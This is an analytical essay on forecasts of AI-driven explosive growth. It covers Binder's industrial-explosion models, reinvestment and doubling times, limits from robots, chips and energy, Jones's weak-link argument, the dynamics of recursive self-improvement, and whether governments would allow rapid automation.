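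On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2031 in December 2024 to about 2033 a year later. In 2020 it had been about 50 years away. A date that moves later isn't necessarily a sign of a bad forecast. If a forecaster always gives general AI an 11% chance of arriving each year, their median will always be about six years away, so it will move one year later with every year that passes without general AI. About half of the two-year move on Metaculus therefore needs no other explanation.

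### From test scores to factories

Benchmark results are most informative about tasks that resemble the benchmark's own. The problems in RE-Bench give quick feedback, as Epoch AI notes, so a high score has much the same limits as a win in a programming contest. Real AI research also involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

Revenue is better evidence that people find AI useful, and even the optimists underestimated its growth. The survey's starting figure was already out of date, but that explains only part of the error. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion. Still, $30 billion a year is about a tenth of a percent of American output, and revenue measures what customers pay, not how much more they produce.

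There is less evidence about physical production, and it gives no sign that forecasters expect too little. Hydrogen and carbon capture, which both need expensive equipment, fell short of forecasts. The institute's experts expect the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, doubling about every four and a half years. Nobody can score that forecast yet. It could be too low by as much as the mathematics forecasts were if AI labour makes construction much faster, or it could be too high, as the hydrogen forecasts were.

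The people with the best short-term records disagree about the long term. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no relation to how likely people thought a global catastrophe was by 2100. Some of the next questions, due in 2030, concern the economy more directly, including how many people in rich countries are in the labour force and how much of American output comes from software. Unlike an exam score, these numbers would eventually have to change if machines were replacing people throughout the economy.

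## From possible to likely

Binder's calculations suggest that a fully automated economy could double in about a year using known production methods. Grilo (2026), in the Effective Altruism Forum post *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, agrees that an industrial explosion is possible, but thinks we can learn very little from these calculations about how likely it is.

Anyone who expects it to happen also has to believe that someone will develop AI that can do nearly all the work, and that the owners of the machines will use much of the output to make more machines. They also have to believe that industry will shift from consumer goods to heavy equipment without running short of anything essential, and that governments will allow all this.

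If these four conditions were independent and each had a 70% chance, the chance of all four would be 0.7^4, or 24%. But they aren't independent, because AI that could run a chip factory would also help to build power stations. Most are also matters of degree. Low reinvestment would slow growth, while a lack of capable AI or a firm political refusal could prevent it.

### How much gets reinvested

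Davidson roughly estimates that each doubling would take five times as long if people kept reinvesting only about 20% of output instead of all of it.

Even this may be too fast, because most of today's investment only replaces equipment that has worn out. Suppose that capital can produce 79% of its own value in a year and that a tenth of it wears out. If people reinvest everything, the economy grows at 0.69 a year and doubles in one year. If they reinvest a fifth, it grows at

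0.2 × 0.79 − 0.10 = 0.058

a year, and doubling takes 12 years.

Binder gets a doubling time of 2.2 years by letting people choose how much to save. The calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a standard model in which a planner weighs consumption now against consumption later. The best growth rate is

g = (G − ρ) / η,

where *G* is the rate with everything reinvested, *ρ* measures how much less people care about the future than the present, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Binder's *G* is 0.59, which allows for construction delays and more expensive mining. With a *ρ* of 0.1 and an *η* of 1.5, the formula gives 0.33, almost exactly Binder's result of 0.32. People would then be reinvesting a little over half of what remains after replacing worn-out equipment. Most estimates of *η* lie between 1 and 2, which would put the doubling time between 1.4 and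 2.8 years.

Davidson's calculation assumes that people keep investing as they do today, while Binder's assumes a planner who invests more because returns are much higher. Binder's assumption is more reasonable, since people now invest little partly because new factories would have no workers. But the discount rate, *ρ*, could be much higher if people feared that a war or an AI disaster would destroy their savings. If *ρ* were 0.3, the doubling time would be 3.6 years.

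Binder also expects competition to encourage saving. Suppose two countries start at the same size and could each grow at a rate of 0.8 per year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will produce more than twice as much as the second after two years. A few countries that save heavily could therefore end up with most of the world's industry, even if the rest preferred to consume.

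One reader of Binder's work wondered who would buy all these products. Another answered that factories can keep building factories without any customers, and that an arms race could absorb any amount of output. The first reader replied that these were special scenarios, not a normal continuation of today's economy. There is plenty of ordinary demand for the first few doublings, though. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. But most of these people could buy the products only if they owned some of the machines or received a share of the income.

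### How long the first doubling takes

An economy can double every year only once it has the right mix of industries, and today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder starts with a simple model of the shift. Investors put a fraction *s* of today's output into a separate sector of robot factories, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at a rate *g*. If the economy needs *κ* dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, the new sector produces as much as the old one after

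t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gκ/s)

years. Suppose that *g* is 0.6, *κ* is 3 and *s* is 13%, roughly the share of output that the United States now invests in physical capital. The new sector then catches up in 4.5 years. Investing only 0.1% of output would lengthen this to 12.5 years, because compound growth makes up for most of the small start. Binder's own figures are about five and about twelve years.

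Binder then modelled 71 industries separately, with people consuming at least as much as they do now. Machinery and metal production double within months, but electricity and other utilities take years, because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of equipment. Binder treats utility output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

| Assumptions | Years until energy output doubles | Years until it quadruples |
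|---|---|---|
| Current working hours, no delays | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Round-the-clock work, no delays | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Round-the-clock work, half of output reinvested, half-year delays | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| Round-the-clock work, 30% reinvested, one-year delays | 6.7 | Over 10 |

Binder considers four to five years most plausible for the first doubling. Reinvesting more than about 70% of output would not shorten that time, because the industries that make machinery can't expand any faster. Taking apart existing buildings and equipment for their materials would save at most a few months.

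In the third row, energy output grows by about 17% a year during the first doubling and 35% a year during the second. By this measure, growth would pass the usual threshold for explosive growth only after about four years of full automation.

These times are the fastest a planner could achieve by knowing from the first day that machines can do everything. Real investors would have to find this out, and some would lose money along the way. The economist Ricardo Caballero has modelled an AI boom in which investors start out too optimistic. If companies install enough capital before investors realise their mistake, the economy keeps that capital and wages rise. If investors realise it too soon, the transition fails even though the technology works.

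On the other hand, the economy might already have partly shifted towards robots and machinery by the time full automation arrived, which would shorten the first doubling.

### Robots, chips and power

Binder argues that robot bodies are already good enough for most physical work. People began using remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material in the late 1940s, and later used them to build structures under water and perform surgery. These uses show that a machine under competent control can do skilled work, but not that it would be fast or cheap, because people used such machines mainly where nobody could safely or easily go.

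Prices are falling, however. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. AI systems can already control robots well enough to fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. But Binder doesn't think current AI is close to doing everything people can do, and has tried without success to automate his own job.

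In Binder's model, the economy has more than 20 million robots after about four years. He compares this with an Epoch AI study, which found that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. The study estimated doubling times of 10 to 16 months for established kinds of robots. Manufacturers had built fewer than 100,000 humanoids by 2025, so reaching 20 million would take between seven and eight doublings, or roughly six to ten years at those rates. Reaching that number in four years would require faster growth or a much larger initial stock.

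The energy capacity available to AI is growing by 15% a year and chip production by 45%, according to a Stanford course page based on Epoch AI's estimates. At these rates, chip production doubles in under two years, while energy capacity takes five. In Binder's most plausible cases, the whole economy would have to expand its energy supply at least as fast as AI companies are now expanding theirs. Total American electricity generation hardly grew between 2007 and 2020.

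The reader who expected chips to hold back Binder's automated economy thought they might do so only after about four doublings. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that the calculation was about an economy already arranged to grow fast. Another reader suggested that production of the most advanced chips might be hard to scale up because it needs very complex lithography machines, but that older kinds would be much easier.

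On Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation, a server with eight AI chips can replace about 130 people. Replacing the roughly 160 million workers in the United States would then take 1.2 million servers, or about ten million chips. Manufacturers already sell millions of such chips each year. But if AI needed a thousand times as much computation, replacing the same workers would take ten billion chips, and chips would be scarce from the start. Binder accepts that this shortage would slow growth, but expects the cost of running AI to keep falling.

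People who know the chip industry tend to expect slower expansion. The author of *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, who spent more than three years building and deploying AI in chip factories, guesses that AGI would raise the industry's growth rate by only 20% to 30%. Growth in advanced chips would then rise from 14% a year to between 16.8% and 18.2%, so output would still take more than four years to double. (The 45% on the Stanford page probably refers to AI chips, whose makers can take over factory space from other products.)

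Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, identify a shortage of skilled people as a limit. They conclude that new factories alone are unlikely to provide more than 10^36 operations of computing capacity in total by 2034. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, that would equal about 4,000 years of brain work for every person alive, so 10^36 is a looser limit than it sounds. Very capable AI might also relieve the shortage of skilled people, if it could learn the skills that chip engineers now acquire on the job.

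### The slowest essential task

Suppose a house takes 95 hours of building work and five hours of inspection. Robots take over the building and finish it almost instantly. If the builders can't become inspectors, the town completes no more houses than before, because all its inspectors were already busy. If they can, the town has 20 times as many inspectors and completes 20 times as many houses. After that, better robots make no difference, and the rate of completion grows only as fast as the town adds inspectors or speeds up inspections.

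More generally, if machines take over a share *a* of the work and everyone else moves to what remains, output can rise by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − a).

Automating 2% of the work raises output by only about 2%, even if the machines are infinitely fast. Automating a third raises it by half, and automating 95% raises it 20-fold.

The economist Charles Jones calls the tasks that people still have to do *weak links*. In his view, growth depends less on what machines do very well than on what is essential and hard to improve, so weak links could delay a growth explosion for a long time. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then somebody would probably have automated the remaining tasks.

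Jones and Binder therefore disagree mainly about how much work will be left and for how long. Binder's answer is good if most people can learn the missing work quickly, but weaker if the work takes ten years of training. It doesn't help at all if production can't proceed without a court ruling or a piece of land.

Binder adds that an economy can build machines quickly even if people still work as babysitters and singers. This is true of physical production, but such jobs complicate forecasts of gross domestic product (GDP). Suppose people spend 30% of their money on manufactured goods and the rest on services that only humans provide. If the output of goods doubles in a year, GDP grows by roughly 30%. As goods become cheaper, their share of spending may fall to 3%, and another doubling then adds only about 3% to GDP. So Binder is too quick to conclude that economists who predict slow growth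 must be assuming full automation won't happen.

Acemoglu makes a different argument, which doesn't depend on a task that machines can never do. He expected companies to find it profitable to use AI for about 4.6% of tasks within ten years. If AI saves 27% on each of those tasks and labour makes up 57% of costs, productivity rises by about 0.7% over the decade, and extra investment brings the gain in output to about 1%.

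Binder objects that this estimate essentially freezes AI at its 2023 level for ten years. The objection is fair, and the method also fails for large changes, because it leaves out machines that build more machines. But Acemoglu was estimating what companies would do within ten years, and Binder's tables don't cover that. Electrification shows that companies can take decades to reorganise around a technology that already works. Binder thinks such a delay would matter little compared with our uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. That may be true over a century, but a ten-year delay matters to somebody judging whether change will take years or decades.

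In their 2023 review, Erdil and Besiroglu are more sympathetic to the idea of explosive growth. They argue that AI could restore the loop between output, workers and ideas that once sped up growth. Doubling the number of machines and AI workers would more than double output, because some of them would do research that made the others more productive.

They also examine nine objections and tentatively conclude that most are unlikely to be decisive, but they leave open how far regulation and physical bottlenecks would slow growth. Jones's reply is the best, because their argument requires AI that can replace people in nearly everything, and until such AI exists, the remaining human work limits growth. Their estimate of about a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 assumes that someone develops such AI, so the unconditional probability could be much lower.

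### Feedback in AI research

Binder's calculation doesn't depend on AI improving itself, but such AI could make full automation happen sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) distinguishes ordinary feedback, which AI has had for a long time, from a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Having AI do all the research doesn't guarantee this acceleration, because each improvement also has to make the next one come sooner.

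The philosopher Toby Ord explains a common model of this feedback in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *L* the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β),

where *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does the research on a fixed number of chips, *L* rises in proportion to *A*, so progress depends on A^(1+λ−β). It accelerates faster than exponential growth if *λ* is greater than *β*.

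We can roughly estimate λ/β from past progress. In this model, when research effort grows at a steady rate *r*, software improves at a rate of (λ/β) × r, so λ/β is the second rate divided by the first. Algorithms have been becoming about three times as efficient each year, a continuous rate of 1.10. If research effort means the number of researchers, and this grew by 50% a year, its continuous rate was 0.41. That makes the ratio 2.7, and the feedback easily sustains itself. But if research effort means the computing power available for experiments, and this grew 3.6-fold a year, as it did for the largest training runs, its rate was 1.28. That makes the ratio only 0.86, and the feedback fades unless companies keep adding chips.

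Progress probably depends on both researchers and experiments. If each contributes with a fixed weight, the weight on researchers has to be above about 65% for progress to sustain itself on these numbers. Nobody can directly observe whether progress would sustain itself, because computing power is still growing so fast.

Ord adds that models of this kind usually leave out the *generation time*, the time it takes to go round the feedback loop once. Suppose each generation of AI takes six months to produce the next. After two years there have been four generations. Each may be vastly better than the last, but capability is still finite. For capability to become infinite in a finite time in the model, the generation time has to shrink towards zero. If it halved each time, from six months to three and then to six weeks, infinitely many generations would fit into one year.

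A minimum generation time doesn't prevent very fast progress. If *dA/dt* equals A × ln A, for example, growth is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord expects such a period to end once developers can no longer shorten the generation time. Factories have a generation time too, since somebody has to build them before they can produce anything. Rapid progress in AI software might therefore soon give us a system that can run an automated economy, but building that economy could take years.

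### Whether people would allow it

Governments can slow technological change in several ways. For AI research, Ord lists close monitoring, limits on how much capability may increase each month, pauses at set levels and bans on some methods. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release, because the model was so good at hacking.

The effect of industrial regulation depends on its form. In Binder's calculation for the United States, an average delay of two years for every building would cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49, which still gives a doubling time of 17 months. A fixed quota would slow growth much more. If a government approved ten new power stations every year, their number would grow by ten a year however many robots were available to build more.

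Binder expects competition to keep restrictions from lasting. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in the next one. If the United States didn't allow them but China did, China would soon have far more industry, because a two-year head start means four times the production in an economy that doubles every year. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* suggests that countries such as China and the Gulf states may play a large part in industrial growth, because they have a strong industrial base and more permissive regulation.

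This argument is strong but not decisive. Many countries restricted nuclear power for decades while others kept building reactors, and rich cities still block new housing that would be very profitable. The stakes would be higher with automated industry, especially if military power depended on it. But an automated economy would also be easier to obstruct at first than Binder suggests when he says it could be built almost anywhere. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands has kept it from selling them to China. A few governments acting together could therefore slow other countries down, at least until those countries developed their own machines or managed with older chips.

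Public opposition would also matter most near the beginning. Binder thinks factories might hire more people at first, because robots would be scarce and demand for machinery would rise sharply. Those workers could strike, and governments would still need their taxes. Binder warns that once machines did nearly all the work, governments would depend much less on their citizens, who would find it harder to stop anything.
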